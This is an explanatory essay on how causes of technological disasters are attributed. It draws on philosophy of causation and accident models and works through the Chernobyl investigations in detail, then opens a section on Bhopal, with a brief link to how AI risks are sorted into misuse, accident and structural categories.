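# Proximate and distal causes: how technological catastrophes are attributed

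## What it means to call one event "the cause"

In accident investigation and risk analysis, a proximate cause is one close to the harm in the chain of events, such as an operator's mistake or a stuck valve. A distal cause is further back, such as a design choice, a cut to the maintenance budget, or pressure from a competitor. Technological catastrophes usually have many causes of both kinds, but official reports, court judgments and news stories tend to name only one or a few. Different bodies investigating the same disaster often name different causes, and can do so while agreeing on all the facts.

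American lawyers use "proximate cause" for a cause that a court considers close enough to the harm for liability, even if it is not the nearest one. "Legal cause" is a less confusing name for this, because "proximate" can then refer to nearness in the causal chain. The trigger is the last event in the chain, which sets off the harm.

### The short circuit and the house fire

In *Causes and Conditions* (1965), the philosopher J. L. Mackie describes a house fire that someone puts out before it destroys the house. Experts conclude that a short circuit at a certain place caused the fire. They cannot mean that the short circuit was enough to cause it, because the fire also needed inflammable material nearby, and a sprinkler in the right spot would have prevented it. Nor can they mean that a house needs a short circuit to burn, since an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire.

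According to Mackie, calling a short circuit the cause of a house fire means that it was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that were together enough for a fire, that all of those conditions were present, and that no other sufficient set was. He named such a part an INUS condition, from the initials of "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient". If A is the short circuit, B the inflammable material and C a sprinkler, then "A and B and not C" is enough for the fire. Removing A would have prevented the fire, but so would removing B or adding C, so the logic does not rank the short circuit above the other two conditions.

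Mackie explained the ranking by saying that people ask about causes against a background, which he called the causal field. The experts wanted to know why this house caught fire on this occasion and not on others, and a feature the house has always had cannot explain that. The answer depends on the background. If a man develops skin cancer after exposure to radiation, the radiation may explain why he has it now and did not have it before, but not why he has it when other men with the same exposure do not. Mackie conceded that the choice between treating a feature as part of the background and treating it as a possible cause is generally arbitrary.

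Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied safety in nuclear and other industrial plants, retold the example in *Human Error and the Problem of Causality in Analysis of Accidents* (1990) and considered how the explanation depends on the listener. People from a region of wooden houses and exposed wiring will accept at once that a short circuit caused the fire. People who live among brick houses expect a short circuit to blow a fuse, so before accepting that explanation they want to know what was wrong with the fuse and what carried the flames from the wire to the building. Each audience takes its own normal conditions for granted, and an explanation has to continue until it reaches something the audience finds unusual but recognises.

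### The but-for test and where it fails

Courts first ask whether the harm would have happened without the conduct or event at issue. Robertson (2009) describes this but-for test as whether an identified candidate was necessary for an identified outcome. An event that passes is a factual cause. The legal philosopher Tony Honoré explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005) that "necessary" here means necessary in the particular circumstances. The short circuit therefore passes, even though houses can burn in other ways. The inflammable material and the missing sprinkler also pass.

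The but-for test, which counts as a cause anything without which the outcome would not have happened, admits too much. Bebb and Beebee, in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, list among the things that sending an email depends on the press of the "send" button, the flow of electricity, the oxygen in the room, the Big Bang and the absence of a hungry lion. In Honoré's example, a doctor negligently fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive, and the child conceived as a result grows up and murders someone. But for the doctor's negligence, the victim would be alive. Similarly, a driver speeds for a while, slows to a normal speed and then collides with a lorry at an intersection. Had he not been speeding earlier, he would have reached the intersection at another moment and missed the lorry. Hardly anyone would call the earlier speeding a cause of the crash, and Lipton (1992), in *Causation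 Outside the Law*, argued that this is because it made a collision no more likely.

The test can also exclude too much. If two huntsmen independently shoot the same person at the same instant, and either bullet would have killed, then neither shot passes the test, because the victim would have died without it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. American law students learn it from *Anderson v. Minneapolis* (1920), which Kohn (2022) summarises in *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes*. Sparks from a railway engine started a fire, which merged with another of unknown origin, and the combined fire burned the plaintiff's property. The railway was liable even though the other fire would have done all the damage alone. The evidence was less clear than the textbook version suggests. H2O's online casebook entry, *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. P. & S. St. M. R.R. Co*, records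 that it was unclear at trial whether the railway's fire, the independent fires or some combination had done the damage.

Mackie considered a similar case, in which lightning and a tramp's cigarette strike the same straw in the same barn at once, and he thought ordinary speakers would hesitate to call either one the cause. A court, however, has to settle each defendant's responsibility separately. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars that publishes influential summaries of the common law, adopted the rule in *Anderson* that where each of several acts alone would have caused the harm at the same time, each counts as a factual cause. Some theorists, including Honoré, prefer to replace the test with one that asks whether the event was a necessary member of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Each fire passes, since each belongs to a sufficient set that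 leaves the other fire out. The new test includes causes that the old one wrongly excluded, but it still admits too many, which is the bigger problem in most disasters.

### Choosing among factual causes

Causal selection means picking one or a few of an event's factual causes as "the" cause. In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill thought people do this without any principle. When a man eats from a dish and dies, everyone says the dish killed him, though his constitution, his health at the time and perhaps even the weather were equally necessary. For Mill, the real cause is all of these conditions together.

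Mill noticed why the dish stands out. The other conditions were states that might have lasted for years without harm. Eating was an event, it came last, and death followed without further delay. The last condition therefore seems closer to the effect, though Mill insisted that it "has really no closer relation to the effect than any of the other conditions". This is a fair explanation of why triggers attract accident investigators. But Mill denied that people always name whatever came last. They say that the enemy surprised an army because the sentinel was off his post, which is an absence. They say that a chairman's casting vote caused a law when they want to insist on his individual responsibility, although every other vote in favour counted as much. Mill called the choice "capricious". David Lewis, whose 1973 theory of causation shaped much later philosophy, declined to discuss it, writing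 that he had "nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination".

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Honoré argued that ordinary people follow two principles when they call one event "the cause", and that judges who appeal to "common sense" follow them too. *Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers 2018) labels these principles abnormality and choice. People name what departs from the usual course, so they blame a house fire on a short circuit and not on oxygen, but they may well blame the oxygen in a laboratory that takes precautions to keep it out. Similarly, if a hurricane hits an area that has never had one, the hurricane is the cause of the damage. People also give special standing to a free and deliberate human act. If a man who knows that a hurricane is coming secretly weakens his neighbour's roof, he is the cause of its collapse.

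Dray (1986), who supplied the hurricane example, concluded in *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts* that abnormal events and free acts work as stopping places in long causal chains. An investigator will trace the roof's collapse past its weakened state to the neighbour who weakened it, but will be reluctant to go on to whatever made him that way.

What counts as abnormal depends on the standard. In an example that Dray takes from Hart and Honoré, a peasant blames a famine on the drought, because it normally rains. Officials of a world food authority blame the government for keeping no reserves, because droughts are common enough that a government ought to prepare for them. Dray points out that the officials' standard is partly moral, because they compare the government with what others with similar duties and powers would do, while the peasant expects nothing of it. Similarly,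 when a worker skips a safety step before an industrial accident, the omission looks abnormal if the standard is the rule book, but not if the standard is the behavior of colleagues who all skip the step.

Lipton found the principles too narrow. Many old people die of pneumonia, and this isn't abnormal, but pneumonia can still be the cause of a particular death. He also doubted that a later free act always displaces an earlier fault. If someone negligently leaves a lift shaft open and a boy posing as the lift operator invites a visitor to step in, one would blame the boy but might also say that leaving the shaft open was a cause of the injury.

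Experiments since then have mostly favoured Hart and Honoré over Mill on whether people follow a pattern when they pick out "the cause". In a study that Bebb and Beebee recount, Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser told 18 undergraduates about a receptionist who runs out of pens after an administrative assistant, who was allowed to take pens, and a professor, who was not, have each taken one. The students tended to agree that the professor had caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant had. The sample was very small, but later researchers have repeated the result many times with other people and other stories. Bebb and Beebee caution that such ratings do not show whether people think the assistant was no cause at all or only a cause less worth mentioning.

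In a 2025 paper, James Woodward, in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, rejects the charge of caprice and asks what purpose the pattern could serve. One candidate is a formula from Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Knobe. A cause C gets the score

P(C absent) × N + P(C present) × S,

where N is the chance that the effect would have failed to occur had someone removed C, and S is the chance that it would occur if someone put C in place. Suppose a forest fire needs both lightning and dry leaves. N is then 1 for each, and S for each is the probability of the other. If lightning is present on 1% of occasions and dry leaves on 90% (invented figures), lightning scores 0.999 and the leaves about 0.11. The rare condition wins. Where either of two causes would have been enough and both are present, N drops to 0, S is 1, and the commoner cause wins. Experimenters have found both patterns, though the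 formula does not fit everything. In one experiment with animated balls, two balls both had to get past blockers to push a third through a gate. When both failed to get past, the formula favoured the ball that usually failed, and participants split evenly.

Woodward is more drawn to the idea that naming a cause tells people where best to intervene. His example is a malnourished patient who dies of an infection. A coroner will record the infection as the cause, but a public health researcher may well name malnutrition. Woodward thinks there is much to be said for the researcher's choice, because without this infection the patient would probably have caught another, whereas a well-fed patient would have survived most of them. He knows of no experiments on which cause people choose in this case, so his argument is about which they ought to choose. It supports sometimes preferring a distal cause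 to a proximate one.

This account is incomplete for accident investigators, who want to prevent the next fire. If a fire needs both lightning and dry leaves, removing either would prevent it, and rarity is no reason to choose one over the other. Woodward partly concedes this in a footnote, observing that lightning is rare but hard to do anything about, and that ease of intervention might also matter.

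### Where an investigator stops

Rasmussen's paper starts from that practical end. An analyst works backwards from the harm, every event on the way has causes of its own, and nothing in the chain marks the place to finish. Some stop rule has to end the search, and the analyst seldom states it. In Rasmussen's account the search usually ends at one of three points:

- The information runs out, and the analyst cannot follow the path any further.
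- The analyst reaches a familiar abnormal event that will pass as a reasonable explanation.
- The analyst reaches something for which a cure is available.

What people find familiar and what they can fix depend on their jobs, so Rasmussen expected an operator, a supervisor, a designer and a judge to reach different conclusions about the same accident.

Rasmussen then distinguished three aims of an analysis. Someone who wants to explain an accident can stop once the story fits what the audience already knows about such events, as with the wooden and the brick houses. Someone who wants to allocate responsibility stops at a person who made an error and had control over their own acts. He considered this rule unfortunate in practice because it draws attention to the people directly involved just before the accident, whose situation may have been precisely what deprived them of control.

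An analyst who wants to improve the system should stop tracing causes at a link that has a known, effective cure. Breaking any link, even an entirely normal one, would have prevented the accident, so an analyst who looks only at unusual events will miss some of the best remedies. In the house fire, a search for an explanation might end at a worn cable, and a search for who was responsible might end at the electrician who passed it as sound. A search for improvements might end at the missing sprinkler, although most houses don't have one.

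Dray would have objected to part of this. He imagines an inquiry that traces a plane crash to a mechanic who failed to correct a fault. A second inquiry, concerned with responsibility, finds that the pilot could have dealt with the fault in the air but did not, and settles on the pilot. On Rasmussen's view, both may be right for their purposes. Dray held that one of them must have reasoned badly, because if the pilot's omission is a good enough place to stop for assigning responsibility, it is also good enough for explaining the crash. His argument has some force against a sharp line between explaining and assigning responsibility. It does not affect the third aim, finding a cure, because he was discussing abnormality and free choice as criteria, and the availability of a cure is neither.

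This disagreement affects how people classify the risks of artificial intelligence. A common scheme, the triad, divides them into misuse, where someone uses an AI system wrongly; accident, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended; and structural risk, where harm comes from the incentives and environment that shape the technology or that the technology shapes. Some researchers argue that people who sort harms into misuse and accident look only at the last causal step. If they are right, the label on a disaster depends on a stop rule, and an analyst with a different aim could put the same event in another category. Past catastrophes can be used to test this, because several bodies have often traced the same causal chain and stopped at different links. For each catastrophe, we can ask which rule each body followed and whether a different rule would have changed the category.

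## Chernobyl, 1986: the official cause moved from the operators to the reactor

On 26 April 1986, reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a test. Two workers died from the explosion that night, and 28 more people died of radiation sickness within a few weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), examined the causes in two IAEA reports. It mainly blamed the operators in *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-1, 1986), then put more weight on the reactor's design in *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992). Because the same group reached both conclusions, one can ask how much of the change came from new facts and how much from choosing differently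 among facts it already had.

### The night of the test

In a nuclear reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, and each split releases heat and more neutrons. The new neutrons have to slow down before they can split more atoms. In most Western reactors the cooling water slows them, so if the water drains away, the chain reaction stops. In the RBMK, the Soviet design at Chernobyl, blocks of graphite slow the neutrons and the water absorbs some of them, as Muellner explains in *Three Decades after Chernobyl* (2019). Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water does, so when more of the water boils, the power can rise, and more power makes more steam. Engineers call the steam bubbles voids and this property a positive void coefficient.

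Operators control the power with rods that absorb neutrons. Lowering a rod into the core slows the reaction, and raising it speeds the reaction up. Most rods in an RBMK had a length of graphite hanging beneath them, which kept water out of the space the rod left when it rose. When the rod was fully raised, this graphite sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water below it. When the rod started down again, the graphite pushed that water out first, so the start of a shutdown could raise the power at the bottom of the core for a few seconds.

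Engineers wanted the test to show whether a turbine, still spinning after they had cut off its steam, could power a pump for 40 to 50 seconds, until diesel generators took over. They planned to run it just before a routine shutdown, with the reactor producing 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat instead of its full 3,200.

The operators began reducing power early on 25 April, but that afternoon the grid dispatcher asked them to hold the reactor at half power, which delayed them about nine hours. At 12:28 a.m. on 26 April, while they were switching between automatic control systems, the power fell to 30 megawatts. After such a fall, a by-product called xenon builds up in the fuel and absorbs neutrons, which lowers the power further. The operators raised more and more control rods to compensate. By 1:00 a.m. they had steadied the reactor at 200 megawatts, and they decided to run the test at that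 level.

The reactor was now in a dangerous state. At low power, a little extra heat produced a lot of steam, and with so many rods out of the core, that steam had an unusually strong effect on the power. The raised rods also had water under their graphite. Operating rules required a shutdown if the number of rods in the core dropped to the equivalent of 15, and it was already lower.

At 1:23:04 the operators cut the steam to the turbine. Four of the eight cooling pumps ran on the turbine's electricity and began to slow. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. The control rods, which needed 18 seconds to insert fully, started to move, and the power at the bottom of the core rose. Steam then drove the power higher. Alarms for excessive power went off three seconds later, and Soviet scientists calculated that the reactor reached 100 times its full power within four seconds.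 The fuel broke apart, tubes burst, and the steam threw off the reactor's cover.

This account follows the sequence that INSAG thought most likely in 1992. The instruments could not record events fast enough to settle every detail.

### What changed between the two reports

INSAG wrote its first report in a week, with help from Soviet experts, and relied on an account that Soviet scientists had just presented in Vienna. The group concluded that the operators' errors and violations "were the major factors" and that the "root cause" lay in the "human element". It knew about the positive void coefficient and that the shutdown system was too slow, but it described such features as having amplified the operators' errors. It called the violations "wilful" and "extraordinary". Those words come close to Hart and Honoré's two principles, since they describe a free choice and a departure from the normal.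 The group also warned that it would be surprising if such a hurried report were correct in every detail.

The Soviet scientists in Vienna had not mentioned that the rods could raise the power. Foreign analysts had trouble reproducing the surge in computer simulations with steam alone, so they looked for another mechanism and arrived at the rods. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987, but engineers had observed it in 1983 at an RBMK in Ignalina, Lithuania. According to INSAG-7, the chief designer told the other RBMK plants about it and promised to correct the design but did not do so, and the plants never adopted the limits he had proposed on raising rods.

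Much of the evidence came from a Soviet commission under Nikolai Steinberg, whose 1991 report INSAG printed as an annex. Steinberg had been chief engineer at Chernobyl, so he had some reason to sympathise with its staff. But he pointed out in an interview with Nuclear Engineering International that the organisations responsible for the RBMK signed a second annex with much the same conclusions. One of them, the Kurchatov Institute, had considered 13 explanations in May and June 1986 and rejected all but one, the rods combined with the void effect, before it prepared the Soviet report for Vienna.

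The commission also revised the order of events. In 1986 INSAG believed the power was already climbing when the operator pressed the shutdown button. Steinberg's commission found nothing in the records before that moment that warranted a shutdown, and it concluded that pressing the button initiated the accident.

Other new facts concerned the rules. INSAG had accused the operators of several violations that either were not violations or had not mattered.

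| Action | INSAG in 1986 | INSAG in 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Running the reactor below 700 megawatts | Forbidden | No rule forbade it, though one should have |
| Letting the power fall to 30 megawatts | Operator error | Cause unknown, perhaps no operator error |
| Disconnecting the emergency cooling system | A violation, but it played no part in the explosion | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval, which he gave; no effect on the accident |
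| Blocking the automatic shutdown linked to the turbines | A violation; this shutdown "would have saved the reactor" | Procedures required it at low power; the shutdown might only have destroyed the reactor a little sooner |
| Leaving too few rods in the core | A violation | Still a violation, and more dangerous than the group had realised |

The blocked automatic shutdown shows how one new fact can alter a causal claim. In 1986 INSAG applied something like the but-for test and concluded that the reactor would have shut down safely when the turbine test began if the operators had left this signal connected. But the automatic system would have dropped the same rods as the button did. Once INSAG knew what the rods could do, it could no longer justify calling the blocked signal a factual cause.

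In 1992 INSAG gave more weight to some findings from its first report, including the void coefficient and the lesson that a nuclear plant should be as far as possible "invulnerable to operator error". It had also coined "safety culture" in that report, for the attention to safety that a plant's staff and managers ought to have. It now found this lacking throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, among designers, manufacturers and regulators as much as among operators.

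New facts seem to explain most of the change. INSAG wrote that its first account would certainly have been different if it had known about the rods. But its reasoning had changed too. In 1992 the group did not claim to know what had started the surge. A pump failure or a burst fuel channel could also have set off an almost identical accident, and the group decided that it did not really matter which weakness was the actual cause. It considered the defect in the rods important because it could have caused the accident, whether or not it had.

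A court could not reason like this, because a defect that might have caused the harm but did not is not a factual cause of it. But the reasoning was sensible for a group that wanted to make the remaining RBMKs safe, because each of those weaknesses needed fixing, whichever one had destroyed this reactor. In the previous section's terms, INSAG had moved towards the stop rule of someone who wants to improve a system.

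### What INSAG still held against the operators

INSAG still faulted the operators, calling their critical actions "most ill judged". It was harshest about the changes they made to the test. When they could not bring the power back to 700 megawatts, they altered the plan on the spot, without approval, although they knew the reactor was in a very different condition from the one the plan assumed. The group also argued that the operators had placed the control rods where they would have compromised an emergency shutdown even without the graphite defect, because a rod at the very top of the core takes too long to have much effect.

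INSAG also recorded mitigating facts. The instruments for calculating how many rods' worth of control remained were about 50 metres from the control desk, and a calculation took 10 to 15 minutes. Operators thought the required minimum was meant to help them keep the power even across a very large core, and nobody had told them that the shutdown system might not work below it.

Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer, rejected even this softer verdict. He was not a neutral critic, since he had drawn up the test programme, was in the control room that night, and later spent almost four years in prison for his part in the accident. Writing in Nuclear Engineering International in 1995, he accused INSAG of continuing to act as a prosecutor after learning that the emergency system had blown up the reactor. He asked how operators could have compensated for design errors they did not know about.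 By his account, the staff pressed the button calmly, simply because the work was finished.

Dyatlov also gave a different history of the 700-megawatt figure. He said he had chosen it himself because he expected to check some safety valves before the turbine test, and checking them needed a lot of steam. He said he then settled for 200 megawatts because that was enough for the turbine test, and that the reactor could have gone higher, though INSAG believed it could not. Dyatlov made the decision, so his account of his motive is evidence, but this is also the part of the story where he had most to defend.

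Dyatlov did admit that the number of rods in the core had fallen to the equivalent of eight, seven below the limit, and he wrote that the operators had those seven on their conscience. He then tried to show that they made little difference. According to a published estimate, changing the number by 25 rods altered the void effect by 0.5 percentage points, so seven rods added about 0.14 to an effect that already stood at 2.5 to 3.0. The arithmetic is correct, but it covers only the effect of steam, and the missing rods also affected the shutdown. Muellner reports, from the commission's work, that with 15 rods' worth in the core an emergency shutdown took six seconds to have even a small braking effect, while with seven rods' worth it raised the power for the first eight seconds. Dyatlov would rightly answer that properly designed rods could never have done this, but given the rods the reactor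 had, the missing ones were still relevant to what happened.

Much of this disagreement depends on what people compare the accident with, as Mackie's causal field would suggest. The Soviet Union had brought 15 RBMKs into operation, all with the defective rods, and they had run for a combined total of more than 100 years. An explanation of why this one exploded on that night therefore has to include the low power and the raised rods, which were unusual. But if the question is why a shutdown button destroyed a reactor, the answer is the design, because in most other reactors pressing the button would have ended the test safely.

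Steinberg's commission gave a reason to prefer the second question. It described how an RBMK running normally at full power, with a permitted number of rods in the core, might automatically cut power after a fault and, within about an hour, reach a state similar to that of the Chernobyl reactor before the accident. Any shutdown at that point could have had the same result, even if no operator had done anything wrong.

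The last human act before the explosion was pressing the emergency shutdown button, which the operating rules required with so few rods in the core. Mill noticed that people tend to treat the last condition in a chain as the cause, but INSAG and the commission both attributed the accident mainly to earlier acts by the operators or to the reactor's design.

### Layers with holes

The psychologist James Reason drew on reports of Chernobyl and other disasters of the 1980s for what became probably the best-known model of how accidents happen. He distinguished active failures from latent conditions. An active failure is an error or violation by someone in direct contact with the system that has an immediate effect. A latent condition is a weakness created earlier by designers or managers that can lie dormant for years. At Chernobyl, running the test at 200 megawatts with too few rods in the core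 was an active failure. The graphite under the rods was a latent condition, and so was the failure to tell operators about the discovery at Ignalina.

Several layers of defence usually separate a hazard from a disaster, and each has holes. In Reason's model, an accident happens when the holes line up. INSAG had listed three such layers in its first report. A reactor should be stable by nature, automatic systems should stop it when safety is threatened, and a strong enclosure should contain whatever escapes. The RBMK was unstable at low power, its shutdown system could raise the power, and its enclosure could cope with only two of its more than 1,600 fuel channels bursting at once.

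Reason thought that investigators could learn more from latent conditions than from active failures, because people can find latent conditions before an accident. The control rods are a good example, since engineers had found their defect three years before the accident.

Larouzee and Le Coze, in *Good and bad reasons*, trace how Reason's diagram developed. Reason first compared latent conditions to pathogens that live in a body until something weakens it. In 1987, while John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, was staying with him, the two sketched a diagram on a napkin in a pub. Wreathall drew the overlapping planes and Reason added the holes. In the version Reason published in 1990, the planes ran from senior decision-makers through line managers and working conditions to the work itself, with the defences at the end.

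A 1993 version added a route by which a management decision could damage the defences without any mistake at the front line. By 1997 Reason had also replaced "latent errors" with "latent conditions", because a decision can create a weakness even if it wasn't a mistake at the time. The famous version, published in 2000 in a *British Medical Journal* article for doctors, showed slices of Swiss cheese, an idea Reason took from the air safety investigator Rob Lee. Every slice was now a barrier, and the drawing no longer distinguished active from latent failures, although the article's text still did.

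This made the picture easier to remember but less useful for attribution. One could place a designer's choice and an operator's error on different planes of the 1990 diagram, but the 2000 version shows both simply as holes in slices, without indicating which came first or who could have closed each one.

In a survey published in 2005 and summarised by Larouzee and Le Coze, Thomas Perneger showed the drawing without any text to health professionals who regularly used the model, and asked multiple-choice questions about its parts. Most knew that a slice was a barrier and a hole a failure, but only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes. About half understood that the arrow through the holes led towards an accident, while the others thought it led to an error. Most saw that closing a hole would make the system safer, but few chose adding another barrier.

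Perneger had included only people who felt comfortable with the model, so a wider group might have done worse. The result for the arrow is the most worrying for attribution. Reason drew the model to move attention away from the person who made the last mistake, but about half of these users thought the mistake was what needed explaining.

### Dominoes and independent barriers

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, considers the model out of date. Larouzee and Le Coze report that she calls it another version of H. W. Heinrich's 1930s domino model, in which a person's background leads to a personal fault, the fault to an unsafe act, the act to an accident and the accident to an injury. She also objects that the later model assumes barriers fail independently and includes no causes of failure beyond missing barriers.

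Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, replies that the domino comparison confuses two kinds of cause. The fall of the first domino is sufficient to bring down the rest, but when one of Reason's barriers fails, the next should normally hold, and an accident happens only if they all fail. Each failure is therefore a factual cause, but none is sufficient by itself. Hopkins adds that latent conditions are the deeper causes that Leveson says are missing. He wrote the essay for a volume in Reason's honour and says that Reason shaped his own work, but Reason's 1997 book, as Hopkins presents it, supports him on both points.

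His answer on independence is weaker. Hopkins concedes that real barriers often depend on one another, and that sometimes the collapse of one brings down the rest, but he says that this is no fault of the model. At Chernobyl a single condition opened several holes. By raising the rods, the operators strengthened the void effect, slowed the shutdown and put water where the graphite would displace it. The designers had given one set of rods the jobs of steering the reactor, keeping it stable and stopping it, and INSAG criticised them for this. Reason's diagram does not rule out such a link, but it does nothing to bring it to anyone's attention. An engineer who counted the layers at Chernobyl would have believed the reactor to be safer than it was. (How much dependence changes the odds of several defences failing together is a matter for the next section.)

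The Swiss cheese model also fits Chernobyl poorly in a way that neither Leveson nor Hopkins discusses in these exchanges. Each slice represents a defence, which can fail to stop a hazard but cannot produce one. Chernobyl's shutdown system was a defence, yet it produced the surge that destroyed the reactor when the operator activated it. Calling this a hole in the slice would use the same word for a brake that does not work and a brake that accelerates the car.

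Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, made a broader complaint. He divided accident models into simple linear ones such as Heinrich's, complex linear ones, and systemic ones in which causes and effects act on each other, and he classed Reason's as complex linear. Larouzee and Le Coze answer that the model is systemic because it covers the whole organisation, including its senior decision-makers. Hollnagel uses "systemic" for models that represent feedback, while Larouzee and Le Coze use it for models that reach beyond the front line. Reason's Swiss cheese model does reach that far, but it does not represent feedback. Its arrow through a row of holes is a poor picture of what happened at Chernobyl, where the operators raised rods because the power had fallen, and this changed how the reactor would respond to their next action.

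Larouzee and Le Coze also suggest that some criticism of the model has commercial motives, since safety consultants compete to sell methods. They acknowledge that Reason had a commercial interest too, because he and Wreathall ran a consultancy together. These motives do not affect whether the objections are sound. It matters more that Reason, whom they quote, said no experiment could refute the model and that he had never meant it to be scientific in that sense. If so, investigators can use it as a reminder to look for latent conditions, but not to determine whether a particular condition was a factual cause or when they have gone back far enough.

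### Why stop at the designers?

Reason worried about that last problem in 1997, three years before the Swiss cheese version of his model appeared, when he wrote that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes far from the accident in time and place. Mark Young and colleagues, whom Larouzee and Le Coze quote, warned in 2004 that investigators who applied the model rigidly could end up on a witch-hunt for hidden offenders when the main cause was an ordinary mistake by someone at the front line.

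Chernobyl had many distant causes. Steinberg's commission traced the choice of reactor back to the 1960s, when planners compared three designs and found the RBMK the worst on engineering and economic grounds. Two ministries first approved a different design, but switched to the RBMK in 1969 because its equipment was easier to get. One of them, the Ministry for Intermediate Sized Machinery, was responsible for the reactor's design, and until 1984 it also included the state committee that supervised nuclear safety. Steinberg later told Nuclear Engineering International that economics took priority over safety whenever the two conflicted, because the country wanted nuclear power to free its oil and gas for export.

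INSAG mentioned the weak regulator and the pressure to produce electricity, but it mainly emphasized the design, and there are reasonable grounds for that. Physicists could calculate what the rods did, and engineers could fix the problem quickly. The Soviet authorities told INSAG that they had replaced the rods, cut the time for inserting them from 18 seconds to 12, added fixed absorbers to weaken the void effect and set a minimum of 700 megawatts for steady operation. Reforming a ministry takes longer, and nobody can calculate how much safer the reactors would have been under a different one. Muellner doubts that the problem was peculiarly Soviet. He thinks that the design was too complex for its time, and that engineers in other countries could make similar errors with other reactors.

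These grounds do not justify leaving out secrecy. The operators at Chernobyl did not know the nature and causes of a 1975 accident at an RBMK near Leningrad, which some experts regard as a forerunner of their own, or what Ignalina had revealed about the rods. The commission thought that operators who understood the danger might not have accepted the job of protecting the reactor from a runaway, which the designers had left to them. If that is right, secrecy was a factual cause, and an investigator looking for cures has reason to include it, because a letter to each plant explaining the danger might have been enough and would have been even cheaper than fixing the rods.

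The secrecy after the explosion could not have caused the accident, but it affected which cause the world came to accept. Muellner finds that later publications still tend to repeat the 1986 account, and Steinberg says that few people outside the industry noticed the correction. In its April 2026 summary, the World Nuclear Association blames a flawed design "operated with inadequately trained personnel". This explanation covers the designers and the operators but omits the people who kept the operators from knowing about the defect.

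Hopkins suggests narrowing the endless list of factual causes to those that somebody can control. This rule excludes the laws of physics and the weather, but very little inside an organisation. Designers controlled the rods' design, the ministry controlled the designers, and the government controlled the ministry, so an investigator who follows the rule up this chain still needs another reason to stop.

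If the reactor is treated as the technology, the triad of misuse, accident and structural risk can be applied to Chernobyl. The 1986 account, in which the operators used the reactor wrongly, would make the disaster look like misuse. The 1992 account would make it mainly an accident, because the system behaved in a way nobody intended. An account that traced the disaster to the ministry and its need for cheap electricity would make it a structural risk. The change from misuse to accident took new evidence about the rods and the rules, but a further change to structural risk would have needed no new evidence, because the commission's findings about the ministry were already in the annex to INSAG-7.

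## Bhopal, 1984: sabotage or neglect, and how risk studies count causes

The argument about Chernobyl narrowed as evidence came in, but investigators of the Bhopal disaster never agreed on how it began. They do agree on most of what made it so deadly.

Late on 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate (MIC) at a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal. MIC is a poisonous liquid that gives off heat when it reacts with water. The pressure in the tank rose, a safety valve opened, and a cloud of gas heavier than air drifted over the city while most people slept. The plant belonged to Union Carbide India, in which the American company Union Carbide Corporation held a 50.9% stake.

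*The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) puts the release at more than 40 tons. This may be too high, since the tank had held roughly that much and still contained about 13 tonnes of residue, according to *Bhopal sabotage still considered possibility* (Weisman), a New York Times report from a year after the leak. Lawyers for Union Carbide India later spoke of 28 tons of vapour.

Estimates of the deaths differ much more. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) gives 2,000 as a conservative figure. Broughton gives 3,800 immediate deaths, but cites estimates of up to 10,000 deaths in the first few days and 15,000 to 20,000 premature deaths over the next two decades. Many people who had breathed the gas left Bhopal for good, so researchers lost track of them.

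### The defences that night

The plant had several defences against a leak, but Leveson, Broughton and the chemical engineer Fiona Macleod (2014, *Impressions of Bhopal*) say that hardly any of them worked.

| Defence | Purpose | State that night |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration | Keep the MIC cold, so that any reaction starts slowly | Off since June 1984 to save money; the MIC was at nearly 20 °C, against a limit of 5 °C |
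| High-temperature alarm | Warn operators that the tank is warming | Managers had raised its setting from 11 °C to 20 °C to suit the warmer tank |
| Scrubber | Neutralise escaping gas with caustic soda | Off for three weeks, and too small for this release |
| Flare tower | Burn escaping gas | Out of action for three months, with a pipe missing, and too small |
| Water curtain | Bring escaping gas down with a spray | Reached 40 to 50 feet; the gas came out at 108 feet |
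| Public siren | Warn the neighbours | Came on two hours after workers detected the leak, and went off after five minutes |

Some of these defences were out of service and some had never been adequate. The scrubber and the flare were both out of service and inadequate. The difference matters for the but-for test. According to evidence before the Court of Chief Judicial Magistrate Bhopal, in *State of Madhya Pradesh vs. Warren Anderson and Others* (2010), engineers had designed the scrubber to neutralise 3.5 tons of MIC, and it could have neutralised about 13 tons with its reservoir full of caustic soda. Even in perfect working order, it would have let more than half of the gas through.

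There is a better case that refrigeration would have prevented the disaster. Macleod thinks the operators might have had time to stop the release altogether if the tank had been cold and the gauges reliable. Lawyers for Union Carbide India told the court that even a working refrigeration system could not have prevented the release.

### How the water got in

India's Council of Scientific and Industrial Research sent a team under S. Varadarajan, which published its findings in *Report on Scientific Studies on the Factors Related to Bhopal Toxic Gas Leakage* (Varadarajan, Doraiswamy and colleagues, 1985). According to Macleod, the team attributed the water to a routine cleaning job, in which workers were flushing a clogged filter more than a hundred metres from the tank. A worker closed the valves between the filter and the tank, Leveson writes, but nobody inserted a slip blind, a disk that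 blocks the pipe in case the valves leak. The maintenance sheet did not mention one. The person responsible for inserting it had missed his shift, and the company had abolished the post of the supervisor who should have overseen the work.

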